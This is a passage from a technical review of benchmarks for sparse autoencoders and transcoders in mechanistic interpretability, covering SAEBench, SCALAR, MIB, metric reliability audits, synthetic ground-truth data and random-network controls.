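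Consistency between training runs gives VPD little support either. The researchers matched each vector with its closest counterpart from a run with another random seed and averaged the cosine similarities. VPD scored 0.48 for output directions and 0.52 for input directions, slightly above per-layer and cross-layer transcoders trained on KL divergence, which scored 0.44 and 0.35. The same two types of transcoder were far more consistent when trained to reconstruct MLP outputs, scoring 0.81 and 0.61. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case low consistency would not count against VPD. High consistency would not prove that the transcoders trained on MLP outputs are faithful, since a method can make the same mistake in every run.

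## What SAEBench ranks, and how its rankings differ

Most comparisons so far judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs activations or preserves the model's predictions. SAEBench also tests whether people can use the latents to find and change concepts. For it, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds: ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and P-anneal, whose sparsity penalty changes during training to get closer to a count of active latents. The SAEs have three widths, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and six target L0 values, from 20 to 640, though designs that rely on a penalty can miss their target. Each SAE takes its input from the residual stream at one middle layer, either layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B or layer 8 of Pythia-160M. All were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

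### How the tests work

SAEBench has eight metrics. Two are loss recovered and the automated interpretability score. The other six test how an SAE handles concepts that the researchers chose in advance.

**Sparse probing** tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a text is in a particular language. For each text, SAEBench averages each latent's activation over the tokens. It then picks the *K* latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, trains a probe (a simple classifier) on those *K* averages, and measures the probe's accuracy on new texts. The main results use *K* = 1.

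**Feature absorption** occurs when a latent for a general concept stays off because a more specific latent covers the case. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to its latent for "short" and leave the general latent off, which saves one active latent. To measure this, Karvonen and colleagues train a probe on the model's activations for each first letter and treat its direction $p$ as the true direction of the concept. They use sparse probing to find the main latents for that letter. On a token that the probe classifies correctly, latent *i* with activation $a_i$ and output direction $d_i$ contributes $a_i\, d_i \cdot p$ to the concept. If the main latents contribute less than the original activation contains, and other latents make up some of the difference, the score is

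$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{\text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{\text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{\text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p},$$

where "other" covers the remaining latents with a positive contribution. If the main latent contributes 1 and the others contribute 3, absorption is 0.75. SAEBench reports 1 minus the average, so that higher is better.

**RAVEL** tests whether editing latents can change one fact about something without changing related facts. For example, the aim might be to make the model place Paris in Japan but still treat its language as French. The researchers encode the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo", copy some of Tokyo's latent values into the code for Paris, decode the result and insert it into the model. A mask trained on 7,000 examples determines which latents to copy. The RAVEL score averages two scores, one for how often the intended attribute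 changes and one for how well the others stay the same.

**Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, which can therefore rely on gender. The researchers use a separate gender probe to find the latents most responsible for the gender signal, and set the top 20 to zero. They then test the profession classifier on biographies with every combination of gender and profession:

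$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{abl} - A_{base}}{A_{oracle} - A_{base}} .$$

Here $A_{base}$ and $A_{abl}$ are its accuracies before and after the change, and $A_{oracle}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and the direct classifier reaches 0.95, SCR is 0.43.

**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** extends this idea to several classes, such as five professions. The researchers train a probe for each class, set the latents most relevant to class *i* to zero, and measure how far the accuracy of every probe *j* falls, from $A_j$ to $A_{i,j}$:

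$$\mathrm{TPP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) .$$

The score is high if removing the latents for accountants damages the accountant probe and no other. (The published formula has the opposite sign, which would give the best SAEs negative scores.)

The **unlearning** evaluation forces latents related to dangerous biology to negative values and measures how far accuracy on biology questions falls while accuracy on other subjects stays above 99 percent.

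### Rankings at equal L0

The widest Gemma SAEs differ clearly in loss recovered when L0 is below 100. BatchTopK does best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. When L0 is between 100 and 500, the first five are nearly level and only P-anneal and ReLU remain behind.

The designs rank differently on the other metrics. The table compares Matryoshka SAEs with the other designs at L0 values of roughly 40 to 200, and shows which L0 values tend to give the best scores across designs.

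| Metric | Matryoshka's position | L0 with the best scores |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | behind BatchTopK and TopK | high |
| Automated interpretability | not in the lead | low |
| Absorption | best | high |
| RAVEL | best | above 400 |
| TPP | best | above 400 |
| SCR | best | about 20 to 200 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | best or near best | often moderate |

Karvonen and colleagues count Matryoshka as leading on five of eight metrics. The lead on sparse probing is doubtful, because their own summary calls Matryoshka only "near best" there. The leads on SCR and TPP also deserve less weight, because Chanin found that both metrics fail basic checks at their standard settings. The firmest leads are therefore on absorption and RAVEL.

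Matryoshka's weakness on reconstruction and its strength on absorption probably have the same cause. Suppose a token involves 40 concepts, 10 of which are general and implied by the other 30. An SAE that absorbs the general concepts into the specific ones can represent the token with 30 latents, whereas one that keeps them separate needs 40. At equal L0, the second SAE has 10 fewer latents left for everything else, so its error is likely to be higher. Holding L0 equal therefore puts SAEs that avoid absorption at a disadvantage on reconstruction.

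Bussmann and colleagues showed the difference on synthetic data in which specific concepts occur only together with a general one. In a standard SAE, the general latent switched off whenever a specific latent was active. In a Matryoshka SAE it stayed on, because the first few latents have to reconstruct the activation without the later ones.

Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs are often no longer the best. RAVEL and TPP scores tend to peak at an L0 above 400, so a researcher who needs an SAE for the kind of editing these metrics test and can choose any L0 might prefer another design. A comparison at an L0 of 100 is useful to someone who needs an SAE that sparse, but it doesn't show which design can reach the highest score.

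ReLU SAEs do worse than other designs on five of the eight metrics, including loss recovered. But they do best on one-latent probing at a width of 65,000 and an L0 above 200. Tests that stop at an L0 of 200, as is usual, would miss this lead, though it may not be large because probing scores fall within a narrow range. The order of Gated and P-anneal SAEs also depends on the metric. Gated SAEs do better on loss recovered but consistently worse on absorption.

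### Wider dictionaries

Increasing the width from 4,000 to 65,000 improves loss recovered and automated interpretability for every design. It makes absorption worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR also falls for most designs but generally improves for Matryoshka.

A wider SAE has more room for specific latents, and so more opportunities for absorption. Bussmann and colleagues give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. Someone who relied on the general latent would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name.

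SCR could drop with width simply because the test removes 20 latents at every width, which is 0.5 percent of the narrowest dictionary but only 0.03 percent of the widest. Karvonen and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison between widths of 16,000 and 65,000, removing from 5 to 500 latents. Most designs still did worse at the larger width. But ReLU SAEs improved, as did Matryoshka SAEs, which contradicts the paper's statement that only Matryoshka improves on disentanglement with scale. ReLU SAEs started with the lowest SCR scores, so this improvement doesn't make them a good choice.

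Training every width on the same number of tokens also affects these results. The widest SAEs used 16 times as much training compute as the narrowest. With equal compute, they would have trained on only about 31 million tokens, and their advantage in reconstruction would have been smaller. The advantage might not have disappeared, because SAEs with 16,000 latents reached most of their final performance on many metrics by 50 million tokens.

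Wide SAEs converge more slowly than narrow ones, so training every SAE on the same number of tokens may understate how well the wide ones would reconstruct activations if trained to convergence. In an earlier post on the benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues noted that absorption increases with training time. Longer training would therefore probably improve the wide SAEs' reconstruction but worsen their absorption, making the tradeoff between them sharper than SAEBench shows.

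### Other models, layers and training recipes

Matryoshka's advantage on SCR is absent in Pythia-160M. Reconstruction follows the same trends as in Gemma 2 2B, but results on SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption differ substantially. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents professions, spelling and similar concepts less clearly, so there is less for the tests to detect.

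This is plausible, but the SAEs being compared also differ in depth and relative width. They sit about two thirds of the way through Pythia and slightly less than halfway through Gemma. A width of 65,536 is 85 times the number of dimensions in Pythia's activations and 28 times the number in Gemma's. Relative width is unlikely to explain Matryoshka's missing advantage on Pythia, because on Gemma its benefit was greatest in the widest SAEs. Testing several layers of each model would help separate the effect of depth from that of model size.

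Results do vary by layer within Gemma. Karvonen and colleagues also tested the public Gemma Scope SAEs, with widths from 16,000 to about a million, at three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The conflict between reconstruction and absorption appeared in both models. But at the last layer tested in each, unlearning scores were close to zero at every width, so the metric can't be used to rank SAEs there. In the earlier results, wider SAEs were strictly worse at sparse probing in early layers, while later layers gave mixed results.

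In the first release of SAEBench, in December 2024, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than newer designs. They had the most in the second release, in early 2025, after the researchers changed how they trained ReLU SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the earlier result to a high percentage of dead latents. Dead latents can't absorb anything, and they left the ReLU SAEs with fewer working latents than other SAEs of the same nominal width. The definition of absorption also changed. The first version required another latent to supply at least 40 percent of the concept's strength in the original activation, whereas the second set no minimum. Some of the reversal could therefore come from the metric rather than the training.

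### Why there is no single score

Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine the eight metrics into one number. Users want different things from an SAE, and the metrics have different scales and amounts of noise, so any choice of weights would be arbitrary. Matryoshka SAEs lead by 30 to 40 percent on absorption and SCR, while probing scores hardly differ between designs. A plain average would therefore mostly reflect absorption and SCR, even if a user cared only about detecting concepts.

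Counting wins also weights some abilities more than others. Four of the eight metrics (RAVEL, SCR, TPP and unlearning) test disentanglement, meaning whether researchers can change or remove one concept separately from others, while only one tests reconstruction. A count of five wins out of eight would change if the suite had three measures of reconstruction and one of disentanglement. The advice to use an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise also depends on how much each metric matters. It is sensible for someone with no particular task, but a researcher who mainly needs RAVEL-style edits should test higher values.

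### Sparse connections between layers

SAEBench tests each SAE separately, but researchers who trace circuits also need few connections between the latents of different layers. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, propose a benchmark for this. It takes two SAEs at different points in a model and proceeds in four steps:

1. Use gradients to estimate how strongly each latent in the earlier SAE affects each latent in the later one.
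2. Keep the *n* strongest connections and cut the rest.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the predictions of the original model and those of the version with cut connections.
4. Repeat for many values of *n* and compute the area under the curve of KL divergence against *n*.

The absolute score is this area, and smaller is better. The relative score divides the area by the number of possible connections between the two SAEs.

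Fillingham and colleagues compared TopK SAEs with their own Staircase SAEs on a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters. A Staircase SAE reuses all the latents from earlier layers and adds new ones, so its width grows with depth. The table gives scores across each transformer block (attention and MLP together), in units of 10,000. The relative scores are rescaled so that TopK has the same value on both measures.

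| Block | TopK | Staircase, absolute | Staircase, relative | Possible connections, compared with TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 37.4 | 34.8 | 17.4 | 2 times |
| Second | 26.2 | 43.1 | 7.2 | 6 times |
| Third | 33.7 | 69.9 | 5.8 | 12 times |
| Fourth | 18.8 | 42.4 | 2.1 | 20 times |
| Total | 116.1 | 190.2 | 32.5 | – |

Staircase SAEs do worse in three of four blocks on the absolute score but better in all four on the relative score. The paper reports that overall they are 29 percent worse on the absolute score and 63 percent better on the relative score. Those totals add scores in units of 10,000 to scores in units of 100,000 without converting them. With consistent units, Staircase SAEs are 64 percent worse on the absolute score and 72 percent better on the relative score.

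Fillingham and colleagues prefer the relative score because Staircase SAEs have more possible connections, though they acknowledge that adding inactive latents would improve the score. How they compute it is a more serious problem. The curves for both designs stop at 262,144 connections, which is every possible connection for TopK but only a twentieth of those for Staircase in the fourth block. Dividing by the full number of possible connections would make the Staircase score 20 times better there even if the two curves were identical. The absolute score is the better guide here because it at least compares the designs over the same numbers of connections.

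Staircase SAEs were 23 percent worse on the absolute score and 39 percent better on the relative one across three MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small. They have twice as many possible connections in this setting, which accounts for the whole reversal.

A third design, the Jacobian SAE, adds a training penalty on how strongly the earlier latents affect the later ones. Across the MLPs alone, with the best of twelve penalty strengths used for each block, Jacobian SAEs beat TopK by 24 and 10 percent in the two middle blocks and lost to it in the first and last. The reported overall improvement of 8.5 percent contains the same mistake with units. The correct figure is about 1 percent, well within the measurement error.

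The result for Jacobian SAEs also depends on what the predictions are compared with. The standard score compares the cut model's predictions with the original model's, so it includes the SAEs' reconstruction error as well as the damage from cutting connections. Fillingham and colleagues also computed a score that compares them with the predictions of a model that has the same SAEs and all its connections. In the third block, with the strongest penalty, the Jacobian SAE's score was 2.6 times TopK's on the standard score and less than a tenth of TopK's on the second. The penalty had made the connections much sparser and the reconstruction much worse.

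### Circuits and causal variables

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is broader because it compares SAEs with methods that don't use a trained dictionary. It has two tracks and uses four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and working out which person in a sentence receives an object.

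The first track asks which components of a model, and which connections between them, are responsible for its behavior on a task. These form a circuit, *C*. To test it, the researchers give everything outside the circuit the activations from a different input, one that usually has another correct answer. They measure *m*, the model's preference for the original answer over the other one, and define

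$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where *N* is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the correct answer as strongly as the model does.

A comparison at one circuit size could favor whichever method happens to do well there. Mueller and colleagues avoid this by combining results over many sizes, where $C_k$ contains a share *k* of all connections:

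$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk .$$

A better circuit has a higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) and a lower circuit-model distance (CMD). If a circuit leaves out components that hurt the model's performance, *f* can exceed 1, which improves CPR but worsens CMD.

The two can rank methods in opposite orders. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if one part of the model had its activation replaced with the one from the other input.

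| Method | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching on connections | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| The same, averaging gradients over several inputs | 0.14 | 1.05 |
| Attribution patching on whole components, with averaged gradients | 0.33 | 1.87 |

The CPR scores come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition based on MIB. The method with the best CPR has the worst CMD of the three. Its two scores can't describe the same circuits, because CMD would then be at least the distance between CPR and 1, which is 0.87 here. The evaluation presumably builds one set of circuits from components that help the model and another from components with a large effect in either direction. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner among the competition entries either, and note that nobody had matched the entries on compute.

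MIB's definition of circuit size counts each component as all of its outgoing connections, so a circuit made of whole components is large even if it has few of them. Mueller and colleagues think this is why such circuits generally do poorly on CMD. Counting components instead could change that result.

The second track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. For example, a model might add 17 and 25 by storing whether to carry a one. The researchers replace the supposed carry variable with its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If they have found the right part of the activation, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of tests in which the model gives the predicted answer.

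Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions for the variable from labelled examples. Other methods take existing units, such as neurons (here, individual dimensions of the activation) or SAE latents, and learn which to replace. The simplest method replaces the whole activation vector. The next table gives scores for locating the answer to easy science questions in Gemma 2 2B's activations.

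| Units | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Directions from DAS | 88 | 94 |
| Neurons | 82 | 99 |
| Principal components | 78 | 98 |
| SAE latents | 70 | 89 |
| Whole vector | 63 | 100 |

The whole vector ranks last when scores are averaged across layers but first when each method is scored at its best layer, while DAS falls from first to fourth. A perfect score for the whole vector shows only that the answer is somewhere in the activation at that layer. The score doesn't penalize a method for replacing more units than necessary, so the best layer is a poor basis for ranking methods on this variable. The average is more informative because, at many layers, a method has to separate the answer from other information.

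Averaged over layers, SAE latents scored below neurons in all 16 cases where Mueller and colleagues tested both. When scored by best layer, SAE latents beat neurons in three cases, each by one point. This is strong evidence against the SAEs tested, which came from the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections, but weaker evidence against SAEs in general. Six of the 16 cases use RAVEL data, and Karvonen and colleagues found that RAVEL scores generally rise with L0, so SAEs with more active latents might do better.

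More flexible methods can do better than DAS. In the competition, adding nonlinear functions to DAS raised its average score for finding the variable for a city's country in Llama 3.1 8B from 58 to 70. Arad and colleagues warn that such methods may be able to find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't use.

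## Whether the benchmarks are reliable

A small lead in a ranking means little if repeating the test on the same SAE gives a different score. Chanin audited six SAEBench metrics, measuring how much each score changes between runs, whether it improves during training and distinguishes between SAEs, and whether it is higher for SAEs that recover known directions in synthetic data. Five are from the original suite: sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and automated interpretability. The sixth, sae-probes, was added later. It is a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and tunes each probe by cross-validation.

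### Running the same test again

Chanin ran every test five times, with different random seeds, on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE stayed the same, so any spread in the scores comes from the test.

The spread determines how large a difference between two SAEs must be before one run of each can support it. Let σ be the standard deviation of a score between runs. If two SAEs are equally good, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. Researchers don't know σ and have to use an estimate *s*, which here comes from five runs. The difference divided by $s\sqrt{2}$ then follows a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which lies beyond ±2.776 only 5 percent of the time. The smallest reliable difference is therefore

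$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776\,\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s .$$

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
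| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

A gap of 0.01 is meaningful on sae-probes with five latents. On TPP with 50 latents removed, one SAE would have to score almost twice as high as another for a single run of each to show that it was better. With 10 removed, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score. RAVEL's noise is low partly because it averages two scores. Each varies by almost 0.02 between runs, but in opposite directions, so the average hardly changes.

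Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold, though by less than Chanin states. The audit gives thresholds of about 1.6*s* for three runs of each SAE and 1.0*s* for five, but its formula gives 2.27*s* and 1.46*s*. Five runs of each SAE would lower the TPP threshold at 50 latents to about 0.031.

These thresholds apply to two particular SAEs, but most researchers want to compare two methods. Training the same method again with another seed would produce a different SAE with a different score, and repeating the test on the first SAE can't measure that variation.

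### Scores during training

Chanin trained two groups of SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and tested them at many points during training. The first group contains four very different SAEs: a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE with 50 active latents, and one of each with 100. Chanin trained each of them on 1.5 billion tokens. The second group contains four Matryoshka SAEs that differ only in how many smaller groups of latents, from one to four, have to reconstruct the activation at each training step. Chanin trained each SAE in this second group with three seeds, on 300 million tokens.

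Most scores rose as the first group of SAEs trained, but TPP and SCR often fell. When 50 or more latents were removed, both fell for all four SAEs. With 500 removed, TPP fell by 0.026 to 0.062 per billion tokens. Chanin concludes that the two metrics must be measuring something other than SAE quality.

Another possibility is that the SAEs really did get worse at separating concepts, since Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption increases with training. This doesn't fit the TPP results. Absorption spreads a concept over more latents, so it should lower scores most when the test removes only a few, but TPP rose for all four SAEs when 10 were removed. The SCR results fit better. At the same setting, SCR fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs but not for the two Matryoshka SAEs, which resist absorption. That decline is therefore weak evidence against SCR.

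Chanin also divided the spread between the four SAEs by the jitter between checkpoints of a single SAE. The ratio was 14.2 for mean squared error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for automated interpretability. Mean squared error therefore separates the SAEs most clearly, but a consistent metric can still measure the wrong thing.

Comparing the four similar SAEs is a harder test and closer to the choices researchers usually face. For each of 34 scores, Chanin divided the variance into shares due to the design, the training seed and the checkpoint.

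| Metric | Design | Seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| RAVEL | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

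In simulations of pure noise, the design's share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 scores exceed 0.20. Three of them (squared error, explained variance and cosine similarity) measure nearly the same thing, and a fourth is the fraction of latents that are not dead. The other three are RAVEL and sae-probes with one latent and with five.

RAVEL's place among the seven is doubtful. The simulations treated every checkpoint as independent, but checkpoints from one run share a seed. A standard test would divide three times the variance between designs by the variance between seeds. This ratio would have to exceed about 4.1 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The ratio is about 10 for sae-probes with one latent and 8 with five, but only 2.9 for RAVEL.

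For ordinary sparse probing with one latent, the setting used for SAEBench's main probing results, the seed accounts for 14 times as much variance as the design. A different design scored best with each of the three seeds.

The metrics also rank the SAEs differently. Chanin ranked the SAEs on every metric whose signal was at least as large as its jitter and computed the rank correlation between each pair of metrics. The average was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. A low correlation can reflect real differences in ability, because one SAE can be better at reconstruction and another at editing. But sparse probing with one latent and with ten, which should measure the same ability, had a correlation of −0.4 on the similar SAEs. Four SAEs are too few for any single correlation to be precise, so the averages are more informative.

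### Data with known directions

SynthSAEBench, a synthetic dataset by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, lets researchers check scores against the ground truth. Its structure imitates some features of language. Of its 16,384 known directions, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Within a tree, a direction can be present only if its parent is, and siblings never occur together. Most directions are rare, with a few common ones.

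Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these data, covering five designs at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. Each had 4,096 latents, enough for only the most common quarter of the directions. Two measures of the truth are available. The first pairs each latent's output direction $w_i$ with a different true direction $d_{\pi(i)}$, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity, and averages the result over the *n* latents:

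$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\cos(w_i, d_{\pi(i)})| .$$

The second, an F1 score, measures whether each latent is active on the same inputs as the true direction it corresponds to.

Chanin built synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR and computed their rank correlations with both measures. Some tasks concern rare directions for which the SAEs should have no latents, so a good metric should not correlate with quality on these tasks. The three columns under each measure are for 1, 4 and 16 latents in probing, and for 10, 100 and 500 removed latents in TPP and SCR.

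| Test | MCC: fewest | MCC: middle | MCC: most | F1: fewest | F1: middle | F1: most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, one common direction | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.46 | −0.22 |
| Probing, combinations of common directions | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Probing, one rare direction (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 | −0.35 | −0.58 | −0.37 |
| TPP, common directions | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.49 |
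| TPP, rare directions (control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 | −0.03 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| SCR, common directions | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 | 0.41 | −0.34 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing is the most reliable of the benchmarks tested, but its scores saturate. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single directions with more than 99 percent accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP at 10 latents does not correlate with MCC, and at every setting TPP correlates with MCC more strongly on the control directions than on the directions it is supposed to measure.

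SCR's reliability depends on how many latents the test removes. With 10 removed, SCR tracks MCC about as well as probing does. With 500 removed, better SAEs score lower. Even with 10 removed, SCR has a serious fault, because 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true directions. Chanin's case for avoiding both SCR and TPP is weaker for SCR with 10 latents removed than for TPP or for SCR with many removed.

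Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across modified versions of the data. Each correlation comes from only five SAEs, and the correlation between two random rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5, so this range is less alarming than it looks.

The 35 SAEs differ in L0 as well as design, so none of these correlations comes from a matched comparison. For most designs, MCC rises or stays level as L0 increases, while F1 falls. A metric that simply rose with L0, regardless of design, would therefore tend to correlate positively with MCC and negatively with F1. TPP shows this pattern when 100 or 500 latents are removed. Researchers who compare methods at equal L0 need to know whether a metric ranks designs correctly at each L0, which the pooled correlations don't show.

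*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares four SAE designs on toy data with 3,200 true directions in 100 dimensions. On average 20 directions are present, and some are far more common than others. The SAEs all had the correct width, an L0 of 20 and an FVU of about 0.29. TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7 to 9 percent. The SAEs therefore differed widely in how many true directions they recovered, even with sparsity, width and reconstruction error held equal.

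The same four designs behaved differently on SynthSAEBench. At 20 active latents, their FVUs were 0.103 for TopK, 0.156 for JumpReLU, 0.201 for BatchTopK and 0.227 for Matryoshka, and they ranked in the same order on recovery of the true directions. Reconstruction error can therefore predict recovery well on one dataset and not at all on another.

Automated interpretability and RAVEL have no such test, because automated interpretability needs text and RAVEL needs a language model to edit, and synthetic activations come with neither.

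### A language model with known parts

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tried to supply known parts in a model that does process language. They trained small models on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4. Each model has five layers and 256-dimensional activations, and its MLPs compute

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{out}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{in}\,x)) .$$

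In the main model, each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and at most eight are active on any token. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors, the same kind of sum that SAEs and transcoders are trained to find.

The neurons are useful as a reference only if they also make sense to people. Korznikov and colleagues computed automated interpretability scores for 100 neurons, using 20 test passages for each. Each neuron was active on half of its passages, so guessing would score 0.5. They compared the sparse model with ordinary dense models in two ways.

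| Model | Neurons per layer | Interpretability score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |

The sparse model wins by 0.26 at equal loss and by 0.20 at equal width, so the choice of what to hold equal changes the size of the gap but not the winner. The sparse model's disadvantage also depends on this choice, since it needs eight times as many neurons at equal loss and predicts text less well at equal width.

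Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active. The SAE reconstructed the MLP's output from that same output, and the transcoder reconstructed it from the MLP's input. For each neuron's true output vector, they found the most similar output direction among the latents, then averaged the cosine similarities. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. Random directions would score a little over 0.2, because with 8,192 of them in 256 dimensions, some will be fairly close to any given vector. The transcoder also had about a quarter of the SAE's reconstruction error.

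The transcoder stayed ahead when they changed the sparsity or the design:

| Setting | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4 active | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.559 | 0.365 |

Both methods recovered the vectors slightly better with 16 active latents than with the true number, eight, and clearly worse with four. This agrees with the toy experiments of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, where setting L0 too low did more damage than setting it too high.

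This is better evidence for transcoders than the earlier comparisons on ordinary models, because the true vectors are known and the two methods share the same target. But the test favors transcoders. A TopK transcoder has almost the same form as the sparse MLP, so it could reproduce the MLP exactly by learning the same weights. An SAE could learn the same output vectors, but its one-pass encoder would then have to infer from their sum which eight neurons were active. O'Neill and colleagues proved that such an encoder can't always do this when there are more directions than dimensions.

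Korznikov and colleagues reply that the transcoder also wins with four or 16 active latents and with the other designs, which no longer match the MLP exactly. Those versions still choose latents by one linear map and a cutoff, as the MLP does, so the reply only partly answers the objection.

Whether the result carries over to ordinary models depends on how much they resemble this one. The sparse model is tiny, its text is simple, and its training forced the sparsity that researchers only suspect in ordinary models. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 percent of each dense neuron's association, and the dense neurons often responded to unrelated things, as neurons in ordinary models do. Compressing a sparse computation can therefore produce polysemantic neurons, but those in ordinary models may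 have arisen differently, since ordinary models weren't trained to imitate a sparse one. A closer test would be to train SAEs and transcoders on the dense copy and check whether they recover the original sparse neurons.

### Random networks

A control can also remove whatever a metric is supposed to detect. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the models' initial weights, from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and some of these kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input). Another control gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

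They scored 100 latents per SAE by fuzzing. On the largest model, the random copies' scores overlapped with the trained model's at every layer tested, and only the noise control scored near chance. On the smallest models, the random copies scored lower.

The latents themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t ,$$

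where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token *t*, counted over the passages that activate it most. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as latents came to respond to more than particular tokens. In the random copies, it generally stayed low. A random network still passes on which token it received, and a latent for one token is very easy to describe. The description can be perfectly accurate and say nothing about what the model learned.

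Heap and colleagues also show why sparse structure can survive random weights. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, a sum of new directions with the same sparse coefficients. In their toy experiments, random MLPs even seemed to make the structure sparser. They leave open which effect explains the results on Pythia.

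They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and they cite two earlier studies that found a difference. In one, interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. In the other, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Evaluations should therefore report a random network's score next to the trained model's, with a measure such as entropy that distinguishes simple latents from complex ones.

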